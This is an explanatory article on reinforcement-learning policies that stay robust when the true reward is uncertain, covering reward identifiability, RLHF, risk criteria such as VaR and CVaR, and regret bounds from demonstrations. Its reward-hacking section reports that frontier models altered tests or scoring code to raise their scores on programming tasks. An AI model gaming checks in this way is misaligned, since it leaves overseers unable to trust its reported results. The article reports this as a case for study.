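# Robust policies under reward uncertainty

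## The setting: acting for a reward that is not known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that maximise its reward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Textbook problems supply this function, but in most practical problems nobody has the exact function, so an engineer writes down an approximation or a program estimates one from human behaviour. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as the human would. The system never observes it and instead optimises another function, called the proxy reward.

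A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is robust to reward uncertainty if it does acceptably well under all or nearly all of the reward functions that remain plausible. In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, the computer scientist Daniel Brown defines robustness more generally as "acceptable behavior in the presence of uncertainty and unusual circumstances".

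### Return and the occupancy measure

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

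A robot can work in a workshop or in a yard. At each step it either works where it is or moves to the other place. It starts in the workshop, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Work earns 1 per step in the workshop and 2 in the yard, and moving earns nothing. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with an action taken t steps ahead counted as γᵗ of an action.

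| State and action | Reward | Occupancy if the robot stays in the workshop | Occupancy if it goes to the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, work | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Workshop, move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yard, work | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Yard, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Return** | | **10** | **18** |

The 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, and the 9 is the same sum without its first term. The return is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) writes this as uᵀr, where u is the vector of occupancies and r the vector of rewards. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the chosen one under the same reward, so a robot that stays in the workshop has a regret of 8. Some papers, including *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), multiply occupancies and returns by 1 − γ so that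 the occupancies sum to one. The returns here would then be 1.0 and 1.8, so figures from papers that scale differently are comparable only after conversion.

For a fixed policy, return is linear in the reward. An error in one reward entry changes the return in proportion to the policy's occupancy of that entry, so an error of 0.5 in the reward for yard work shifts the return of going to the yard by 4.5 and leaves the return of staying unchanged. Linearity also means that a policy's average return across several possible rewards equals its return under the average of those rewards. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy's action probabilities in every state the policy visits, so a search over policies can become a search over occupancy vectors.

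Listing a separate reward for every state and action is impractical in large problems. The usual approach is to describe each state and action by a few features and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = Φw, where Φ holds the features and w the weights. Suppose the robot's features are output and noise. Workshop work yields 1 unit of output and no noise, while yard work yields 3 units of output and 1 of noise. Weights of 1 on output and −1 on noise reproduce the rewards in the table. Going to the yard then has discounted feature counts of 27 for output and 9 for noise, so its return is 27 − 9 = 18. Uncertainty about the reward is now uncertainty about the two weights. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so the linear form is less restrictive than it seems. However, no choice of weights can represent a consideration that the features don't capture.

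### What the evidence leaves open

Evidence about the true reward usually comes as demonstrations, as comparisons between pairs of outcomes, or as a proxy that somebody wrote by hand.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. If the robot's owner demonstrates going to the yard, this shows only that a unit of noise counts for less than about 1.9 units of output, since 27 − 9 × 1.9 is roughly the 10 that staying would have earned. More demonstrations of the same choice add nothing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem persists even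 with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Potential shaping accounts for part of this ambiguity. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state (unrelated to the feature matrix). If Φ is 0 for the workshop and 5 for the yard, the robot gains 4.5 on entering the yard and loses 0.5 for each step of work there. The return of going to the yard is still 18, since 18 + 4.5 − 9 × 0.5 = 18. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which such changes cannot be detected from each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data. Demonstrations from an optimal expert leave the most ambiguity.

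Real demonstrators are not optimal, and most methods assume that they choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best. This assumption helps a little in inferring the reward, since the frequency of a mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses. It also introduces a new ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, points out that doubling every reward while doubling the noise in the demonstrator's choices produces the same behaviour. Economists have long studied this model as dynamic discrete choice, and they attribute the noise to private shocks that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers more often attribute it to a preference for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two accounts predict identical data when their scales match.

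Comparisons are easier for people to provide, because they only have to say which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, people prefer A 73 percent of the time. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the preferences it predicts. In the robot's endless task, the constant doesn't change the best policy either, because it raises every policy's return equally. But it can change the best policy when actions affect when an episode ends. If a robot gets −1 for each step until it reaches an exit, the best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the best policy is never to leave, although people comparing clips of equal length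 would give the same answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that comparisons can fail to determine the optimal policy in this way. Missing comparisons cause a further problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons, so if poems are ranked only against other poems, their scores have no meaning relative to anything else.

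Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. A judge who never errs reveals only an ordering, whereas one whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve also reveals how large the differences are. With such a judge, unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour and a known noise level are enough to identify the reward of every possible transition. This result depends heavily on the judge erring in exactly the assumed way, and real data sets are finite.

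*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a hand-written proxy reward is only an observation about what its designer wants, and should be interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on that terrain, so the engineer's choice between them gives no evidence about how they value lava. If the robot later encounters lava, it should treat the penalty as unknown rather than zero.

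### From ambiguity to a posterior

The literature commonly represents uncertainty about the reward in two ways. An uncertainty set contains every reward function that is still possible. A posterior also assigns each reward function a probability, which is its probability before the evidence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that reward were true, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) lists methods that produce a posterior from demonstrations, preferences or a proxy reward. In practice, the posterior is usually a few hundred or a few thousand sampled rewards.

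The robot initially assigns equal probability to two possible weights on noise, −1 and −6. Yard work is worth 2 per step if the weight is −1 and −3 if it is −6, while workshop work is worth 1 in both cases. The owner compares one step of each and prefers the yard. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that answer is 73 percent if the weight is −1 and 1.8 percent if it is −6. This one comparison therefore raises the robot's probability for −1 from 50 to about 98 percent.

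Going to the yard now has a return of 18 with probability 98 percent and −27 with probability 2 percent, or about 17 on average. The 2 percent describes ignorance about what the owner wants, not chance in the world. If the owner's wishes were known and noise were heavily penalised on a random 2 percent of days, the average over many runs would settle near 17. But here the weight is fixed and unknown, and if it is −6, every run returns −27. Asking the owner another question can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but not randomness in the world. Brown and colleagues use the standard terms, epistemic risk for the unknown reward and aleatoric risk for the random world, and note that most earlier work on risk-averse learning from demonstrations dealt with the aleatoric kind. The decision criterion determines whether to maximise the average or guard against the −27.

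Some ambiguity is harmless. Two rewards with the same optimal policies are interchangeable for finding an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence suffice for this purpose as long as the environment stays fixed. Perfect comparisons are an exception, because an ordering alone does not determine how to weigh gambles. Ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped reward above, with the 4.5 bonus attached to the act of moving, and the door to the yard is locked in its next building. Pushing at the door earns 4.5 per step and a learned return of 45, compared with 10 for working, but its true return is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward may depend on the state that an action leads to, then for a wide class of evidence, a change in the dynamics leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained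 wherever the dynamics changed.

### Why losses need a scale

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes no choice, yet it turns the robot's regret of 8 into 8,000. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that rescaling can push the loss of a suboptimal policy anywhere between zero and infinity, so a bound on it is meaningless until something fixes the scale. They require the absolute values of the weights to add up to one. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

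normalised regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

A policy with zero loss is optimal, and one with a loss above 100 percent is worse than acting at random. A user can then ask for a loss of at most, say, 10 percent.

With the same evidence and candidate rewards, a method that weighs possible losses against each other can recommend different policies depending on the scale used to measure those losses. The robot loses 8 by staying in the workshop if the weight on noise is −1, and 37 by going to the yard if the weight is −6. In these raw units, the second mistake is more than four times as bad. Brown and Niekum's normalisation brings the two losses much closer, to 4 and 5.3. Dividing by the gap to a random policy gives 74 and 264 percent.

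### Learned reward models and reward hacking

The largest application of these ideas is the training of language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the task usually lasts a single step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written responses. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, and the developers fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs a score, by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotators' choices. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features computed by a language model (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), so fitting the weights is logistic regression on feature differences. The result is a proxy reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging it by its accuracy on new comparisons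 and by the behaviour it leads to, since its raw score has no absolute meaning. The procedure also assumes that one true reward underlies all the annotators' choices, but annotators disagree. Liu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether to target average, subgroup or individual preferences.

In the last stage the developers optimise the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, normally the model from the imitation stage:

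maximise: average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the policies agree. The number τ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, and the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescales. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. At τ = 1 the new policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1, with a divergence of 0.11. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Such a strong preference helps if the reward model has ranked the pair correctly, but otherwise the policy produces the worse response almost every time. The penalty is meant to limit this risk. Liu and colleagues warn that without it a policy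 may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and the policy optimised for the proxy must have a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes functions that nobody would use as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. In one of their examples, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true reward is short commutes, and the two correlate as long as people drive normally.

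The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play in 2016, using the game's score as the reward. According to their account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, and it never needed to finish the course. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* reports that its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping: the points for targets were meant to help the system along the track, but they lacked the potential-based form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so circling became optimal. More capable systems show the same pattern. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation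 that evaluates AI models, reports that the newest models of the time tried, often successfully, to raise their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code.

In both the boat example and METR's, anyone could quickly see that the behaviour was wrong. When the true reward is harder to inspect, we need to know how much uncertainty or error in the reward a policy can tolerate before a guarantee about its true return fails, and what people can do when the reward turns out to be wrong.

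## What a performance guarantee can mean

A guarantee about a policy's true return must specify a standard for the return and whether the policy meets it under every possible reward or only with some probability. Both choices matter because a policy can fully satisfy one reasonable guarantee while badly failing another.

Suppose the evidence leaves three possible reward functions, R1, R2 and R3, and a system must choose one of three policies. The table gives each policy's return under each reward.

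| Reward | Probability | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 62 | 100 |
| R2 | 0.35 | 80 | 70 | 62 | 80 |
| R3 | 0.05 | −200 | 60 | 62 | 62 |

Policy A is the best choice if the true reward is R1 or R2, but it is disastrous if the true reward is R3. Policy B earns less than A under R1 and R2 but avoids the disaster under R3. Policy C earns the same amount under all three.

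### Three standards of acceptable performance

The owner may require a fixed minimum return, such as 50. B and C meet it under every reward, while A has a 5 percent chance of missing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) calls a policy's worst-case return its "security level".

A fixed level makes sense only if zero means the same thing under every candidate reward. Suppose we add 1,000 to all three returns under R3. The policies still rank the same way under R3, and comparisons between outcomes of equal length would not reveal the change. But the worst returns of A, B and C become 80, 70 and 62, so A moves from the lowest security level to the highest.

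Measuring the distance from the best possible return avoids this problem, because the added constant cancels. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a policy ε-optimal if its return is at least the best possible return minus ε, which means its regret is at most ε. With ε = 40, B and C pass under every reward and A fails under R3. This standard doesn't measure how good the best policy is. If all three policies returned −500 under some reward, all three would have zero regret there.

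The owner may instead require the new policy to do no worse than a baseline, such as the policy already in use or a human demonstrator. Constants cancel here too. If C is the baseline, B gains 8 under R1 and R2 but loses 2 under R3, so a strict reading of the standard rejects B. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this standard conflicts with a good worst case. An expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and a different route earns 90 under both. A rule against doing worse than the expert rejects the second route because it earns 10 less under the first reward, even though its worst case is 90 and the expert's is 70.

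### Criteria for choosing a policy

A standard separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. To choose a single policy, the system also needs a criterion that combines three possible outcomes into one score. The main criteria rank A, B and C differently.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 78 | 69.5 | 62 | A |
| Worst return (maximin) | −200 | 60 | 62 | C |
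| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 262 | 30 | 38 | B |
| Return reached with probability at least 0.95 (value at risk) | 80 | 70 | 62 | A |
| Average return over the worst 10% (tail average) | −60 | 65 | 62 | B |

**Maximin** chooses the policy whose worst return is highest. It needs only a set of possible rewards, not their probabilities, but the set must be bounded. If the posterior over rewards is Gaussian, arbitrarily low rewards are possible, so every policy's worst return is minus infinity and maximin cannot rank them. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the same difficulty arises with uncertain transition probabilities, because a common type of posterior leaves every transition possible and makes the criterion useless.

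The best maximin policy may have to act at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples there are two actions, and each gives a reward of 1 per step under one possible reward function and 0 under the other. A system that always takes the same action can guarantee only 0. One that tosses a fair coin at every step can guarantee an average of 0.5 per step, or a return of 5 at γ = 0.9. Maximin normally assumes that the system learns nothing about the reward function while it acts. If the system in this example could observe its rewards, the first one would reveal the true function, and the guaranteed return would rise to 9.5. Grand-Clément also shows that the best maximin policy can depend on the starting state, because a gamble in one state can offset a risk in another, so a maximin guarantee applies to a particular starting distribution.

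**Minimax regret** chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B. B's regrets are 30, 10 and 2, so whichever reward is true, neither of the other policies would have returned over 30 more than B. Randomising helps here too. If the system follows A with probability 9.7 percent and B otherwise, its largest expected regret falls to 27.1. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which deals with choices such as whether to treat a patient, also derives a minimax-regret rule that randomises whenever it is unclear from the evidence which option is better. But the 27.1 is an average over the random draw. If the draw selects A and the true reward is R3, the system's regret is still 262. Grand-Clément adds that randomised decisions can be hard to explain, for instance to doctors.

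Minimax regret is also odd in that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose we add a policy D that returns 0 under R1 and R2 and 110 under R3. The best return under R3 is now 110, so B's largest regret rises to 50 and C's to 48. C replaces B as the preferred policy, although neither policy's returns have changed. Regan and Boutilier remark that the statistician Leonard Savage originally suggested the criterion without endorsing it.

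**Value at risk** and the **tail average** both use the probabilities. Value at risk is the return that a policy reaches with a required probability, here 95 percent. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst cases, up to a given total probability. For A, the worst 10 percent consists of the 5 percent in which R3 is true and another 5 percent from R2, so the average is (−200 + 80) / 2 = −60.

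*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a family of criteria, due to Chen and Bowling, that covers most of these. Each criterion weights the percentiles of a policy's return. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on one percentile gives value at risk. Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest percentile, while the tail average spreads it evenly over a chosen share of the lowest returns, such as the lowest 10 percent. A smaller share is more cautious. In the example, C has the best tail average for shares below about 6 percent, B for shares between 6 and 72 percent, and A for larger shares.

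### Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion

The standard reference for value at risk under an unknown reward is Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Their criterion chooses the policy and a number y together:

maximise y, subject to P(return ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the possible rewards, and the return is already an average over chance events in the environment. The resulting guarantee is that, if the posterior is right, the policy's true return is at least y with probability 1 − δ. As δ approaches zero, the criterion becomes maximin.

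With Gaussian uncertainty about the rewards, the problem has a simple form, which Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write out:

maximise: mean return − z × standard deviation of the return

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For the robot that can work in a workshop or a yard, suppose workshop work is worth 1 per step with a standard deviation of 0.1, yard work is worth 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the two errors are independent. Staying in the workshop has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so its guaranteed return is 10 − 1.645 = 8.4. Going to the yard has a mean return of 18 and a standard deviation of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so its guaranteed return is only 6.2. If the robot instead chooses at random at the start, going to the yard with probability 14 percent and otherwise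 staying in the workshop, the guaranteed return rises to 8.9 because the two errors partly offset each other.

The Gaussian problem can be solved quickly. With general uncertainty about the reward, the problem is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known (Mannor, 2007, *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*), so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Ruan and colleagues object that the Gaussian version requires the exact reward distribution, which is rarely available. They instead seek a percentile guarantee that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of an estimated one. When the estimated distribution is Gaussian or has a similar elliptical shape, they prove that this amounts to solving the ordinary problem with a smaller δ.

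### What a high-probability guarantee leaves out

Applied to regret, the percentile idea gives the guarantee that much of the literature on learning from demonstrations aims for:

P(regret ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

At δ = 0.05, policy A passes this test with ε = 0, because it is the best policy under R1 and R2, which have a combined probability of 0.95. B needs ε = 30 and C needs ε = 38. Someone who saw only these three numbers would conclude that A is perfect and the safest of the three.

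If the probability of R3 rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and that of R1 falls to 0.59, the smallest ε that A can guarantee at δ = 0.05 jumps from 0 to 262. A's mean return falls only from 78 to 75, and its average over the worst 10 percent only from −60 to −88. Hardly any posterior over rewards is accurate to one percentage point, so a guarantee of this kind can depend on a difference that nobody can measure.

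The size of the loss beyond the percentile does not affect whether a policy passes. If A returned −200,000 under R3 instead of −200, it would still pass with ε = 0 at δ = 0.05, although its mean return would be −9,912. One remedy is to report ε for several values of δ, which would show the jump in ε. Another is to report the average regret over the worst 10 percent of cases, which is 131 for A, 30 for B and 38 for C.

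Researchers now also apply this last measure to systems that are still learning. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower limit on tail-average regret that no learning algorithm can beat under every prior. Over a long enough run, the limit grows with the square root of log(1/(4s)), where s, the share of worst cases being averaged, is below one quarter. Looking at rarer cases therefore raises the limit only moderately, by a factor of about 1.9 when going from the worst 10 percent to the worst 1 percent.

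### Why value at risk is hard to optimise

With a finite list of possible rewards, maximising value at risk means choosing which rewards to ignore. If there are 200 equally likely rewards and δ is 0.10, the policy may do arbitrarily badly under 20 of them. For any given choice of 20, finding the best policy for the other 180 is a maximin problem, which Grand-Clément shows to be a linear program. But there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose the 20. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) handles such problems by adding a binary variable for each possible set of parameters, and uses both exact methods and heuristics.

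Search methods that improve a policy in small steps don't solve the difficulty, because a blend of two good policies can have a worse value at risk than either. Suppose one policy returns 100 except under a reward with probability 5 percent, where it returns −200. A second policy has the same returns, but its bad case is a different reward, also with probability 5 percent. Each policy returns 100 with probability 0.95, so each has a value at risk of 100 at that level. A system that tosses a coin between them has an expected return of −50 under both bad rewards, which have a combined probability of 10 percent, so its value at risk is −50. The blend has a worse value at risk because it spreads the risk, even though its worst expected return has improved from −200 to −50. Value at risk is therefore not a coherent risk measure, since coherence requires that diversification never count as extra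 risk.

The tail average behaves better. Over the worst 5 percent, it is −200 for each policy alone and −50 for the blend. In general, the tail average of a blend is never lower than the corresponding blend of tail averages, so maximising it is a convex problem, in which any policy that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall. Brown and colleagues use a formula that makes this explicit, with s for the share of worst cases:

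tail average = maximum over σ of: σ − (1/s) × mean of max(0, σ − return)

For policy A and s = 0.10, the best σ is 80. The return falls short of 80 only under R3, by 280, so the mean shortfall is 0.05 × 280 = 14 and the tail average is 80 − 14/0.10 = −60. The formula is also needed to get the right number from a list of sampled rewards. Textbooks often define the tail average as the mean of all returns at or below the value at risk. That works for continuous distributions, but for A it would include all of R2 and give 45. Because the formula is convex, a linear program can find the policy with the best tail average.

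### Probabilities over rewards, data and episodes

A figure such as 95 percent can refer to possible rewards, possible data sets, or episodes, and papers use similar words for all three.

The δ in the examples above is a probability over rewards. The data are fixed, the true reward is unknown, and 95 percent means that the claim holds for rewards that together have 95 percent of the posterior probability. The reliability of such a statement depends on the prior and the assumed model of human behaviour used to compute the posterior.

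A probability over data sets describes how reliable a method is across the data sets it might have received. A procedure with an error probability of ζ = 0.05 gives a false bound on at most 5 percent of them, but we cannot tell from this whether the data set at hand is one of those. Mannor uses the records of 1.7 million customers of a women's clothing retailer to show how much data sets can differ. Estimates of the same average value from 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each had a standard deviation of 2 dollars and lay roughly between 24 and 31 dollars. Huang and colleagues accept this kind of error when they derive limits on the reward from observed behaviour. They argue that with enough observations, a limit is so likely to be correct that one can treat it as certain.

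Sampling error also arises when a computer approximates the posterior with a finite number of sampled rewards. Suppose a program draws 2,000 rewards from the posterior in the example, where R3 has a probability of exactly 0.05. On average 100 of the draws will be R3, but in about half of all runs more than 100 will be. In those runs the program will report that policy A needs ε = 262, and in the others it will report ε = 0.

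Returns vary between episodes even when the reward is known. If the true reward is R1, policy B's return of 70 may be the average of episodes that return 20 and episodes that return 120. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, study the value at risk of this varying return. They reduce the problem to a search for the highest target that the system can reach with the required probability. Ordinary step-by-step planning fails here because a percentile of the total return is not generally the sum of the same percentiles of each step. Suppose each of two independent steps has a 4 percent chance of losing 100. At the 5 percent level, the loss is zero for each step, but it is 100 for the total because the chance of losing at least once is 7.8 percent.

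Variation between episodes is aleatoric risk, whereas δ measures epistemic risk. Mannor illustrates the difference with a mail-order business, where aleatoric risk concerns a single customer and epistemic risk concerns the average of all customers. A firm with millions of customers can ignore random variation between individual orders, but an error in its estimate of the average customer's value affects the whole business.

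A careful guarantee may need all three probabilities. For example, it might state that the calculation is accurate with probability 1 − ζ over the data, and that the calculation puts the regret of the policy's average return over episodes at no more than ε under all but a share δ of the posterior. This does not mean that 95 percent of episodes will go well. The regret is an average over episodes, as is policy A's regret of 262 under R3.

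### The dispute over criteria

Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile criterion "is neither fully Bayesian nor does it offer a bound on performance". Policy A illustrates the second point, since its guarantee at δ = 0.05 allows a loss of any size. They prefer minimax regret, which bounds the loss under every reward in the set. They also reject maximin as too conservative. Maximin can favour a policy because of a reward under which no policy can earn much, whereas minimax regret penalises a low return only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

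Many researchers think worst-case methods are too cautious. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty* notes that the worst case may rarely occur in practice. In the example, maximin ranks C above B because C scores 2 points more under R3, even though it scores 8 points less in the other 95 percent of cases. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Minimax regret is less extreme, but it also ignores probabilities. It would still choose B over A if the probability of R3 were one in a million, and so would almost certainly give up 10 or 30 points without any benefit.

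Delage and Mannor present percentiles as a trade-off between the optimistic and the pessimistic view. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) argues that a high-confidence guarantee is useful in practice because it makes a policy less likely to disappoint people after its release, and if the guarantee is poor, they find out in time to collect more data or choose another strategy. Brown and colleagues prefer to maximise a weighted sum of the mean and the tail average, with a weight λ on the mean. If the tail is the worst 10 percent, B is the best policy in the example for λ up to about 0.94, and A is best above that. The owner has to choose λ, because the evidence about the reward cannot determine it.

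Huang and colleagues defend maximin as arguably more robust than planning with a posterior, because it assumes no distribution over rewards. This is an advantage when the prior is little more than a guess. However, an analyst still has to decide which rewards belong in the set. If the analyst leaves out R3 as too unlikely, both maximin and minimax regret select A, with a worst return of 80 and a largest regret of zero. These bounds fail as badly as the percentile guarantee if R3 is the true reward. Regan and Boutilier's objection therefore still partly applies to worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound holds for every reward in the set, but it does not measure the chance that the true reward lies outside.

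Ruan and colleagues also defend value at risk over the tail average, arguing that it is easier to estimate from few samples when extreme outcomes are common. In their test, a decision maker saw 1,000 random rewards for each of two actions, drawn from distributions with increasingly fat tails, and had to pick the action with the better 10 percent value at risk or tail average. The fatter the tails, the more often value at risk led to the correct choice compared with the tail average. But value at risk is stable because the most extreme outcomes don't affect it. For example, we can estimate that A reaches 80 with probability 0.95 without knowing what A returns under R3. That stability is useful if losses have a known limit, but if they may be catastrophic, the owner most needs to know the return under R3, however hard it is to estimate.

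## Bounding a policy's loss from demonstrations

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before relying on it, the staff want to know how much worse its policy could be than the best policy under the true reward. Brown and Niekum use this example to introduce a method for calculating an upper bound on this gap, called regret, of the form P(regret ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. The method needs a model or simulator of the environment and a list of features that determine the reward, but not the true reward. It works for any policy, including a hand-written one.

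### How the bound works

The method starts from a formula for how an imperfect demonstrator chooses. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of choosing a as

P(a | s) = exp(c·Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The number c, which many papers write as β, describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At c = 0 every action is equally likely, and as c grows the best action becomes almost certain. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated choices gives the probability of the demonstrations under a candidate reward, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. This approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007).

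In the workshop example, the owner's weight on output is 1, and the robot initially considers noise weights of −1 and −6 equally likely. It then sees the owner move from the workshop to the yard once. With each pair of weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to one, moving at once is worth 0.4 more than working another step in the workshop if the noise weight is −1, and 0.27 less if it is −6. At c = 10, the owner would move with a probability of 98 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second. The demonstration therefore lowers the robot's probability for −6 from 50 to about 6 percent.

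When the weights can take any value, a program samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights, finds the optimal policy under the new weights, and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new weights. It always accepts more probable weights and sometimes accepts less probable ones, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every 20th to reduce the correlation between samples, which left about 495 rewards.

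For each sampled reward, the program computes the policy's regret, also called its loss, and then sorts these losses. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the obvious estimate of the value at risk is the 950th smallest loss, but this estimate is too low in about half of all runs. Each sampled loss lies below the true 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so the number of losses below it has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Brown and Niekum allow for this variation by choosing a higher rank:

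k = ⌈N(1−δ) + z·√(Nδ(1−δ)) − ½⌉

N is the number of samples, z is the standard normal quantile at 1 − ζ, and the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 1,000 and δ = ζ = 0.05, this gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss. The formula relies on a normal approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives about 94 percent confidence for the 961st loss and 96 percent for the 962nd, so a user who needs at least 95 percent would use the 962nd.

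The correction matters most when losses jump. For policy A in the earlier example, 2,000 samples gave a plain percentile of 262 in about half of runs and 0 in the rest. The corrected rank is 1,916, and the loss at that rank is 262 in about 95 percent of runs. With fewer than 59 samples, no rank is high enough at δ = ζ = 0.05, because even the largest loss is too likely to fall short of the true percentile. Drawing more samples makes the percentile estimate more precise, but narrowing the posterior requires more evidence about the owner's wishes.

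### The older bound from feature counts

Earlier guarantees did not use a posterior. They compared the demonstrator's discounted feature counts, μ*, with those of the policy, μ. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy's regret is w·(μ* − μ), where w is the unknown vector of weights. When the absolute values of the weights add up to one, this product is largest if all the weight falls on the feature with the biggest gap:

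worst-case regret = the largest |μ*ᵢ − μᵢ| over all features i

Brown and Niekum derive this bound as a tighter version of one by Abbeel and Ng (2004), which uses the Euclidean length of the whole gap. Suppose the owner demonstrates going to the yard, with counts of 27 for output and 9 for noise, and the robot's policy is to stay in the workshop, with counts of 10 and 0. The gaps are 17 and 9, so the regret is at most 17 by Brown and Niekum's bound and at most 19.2 by Abbeel and Ng's. If the owner's scaled weights are ½ and −½, the actual regret is 4.

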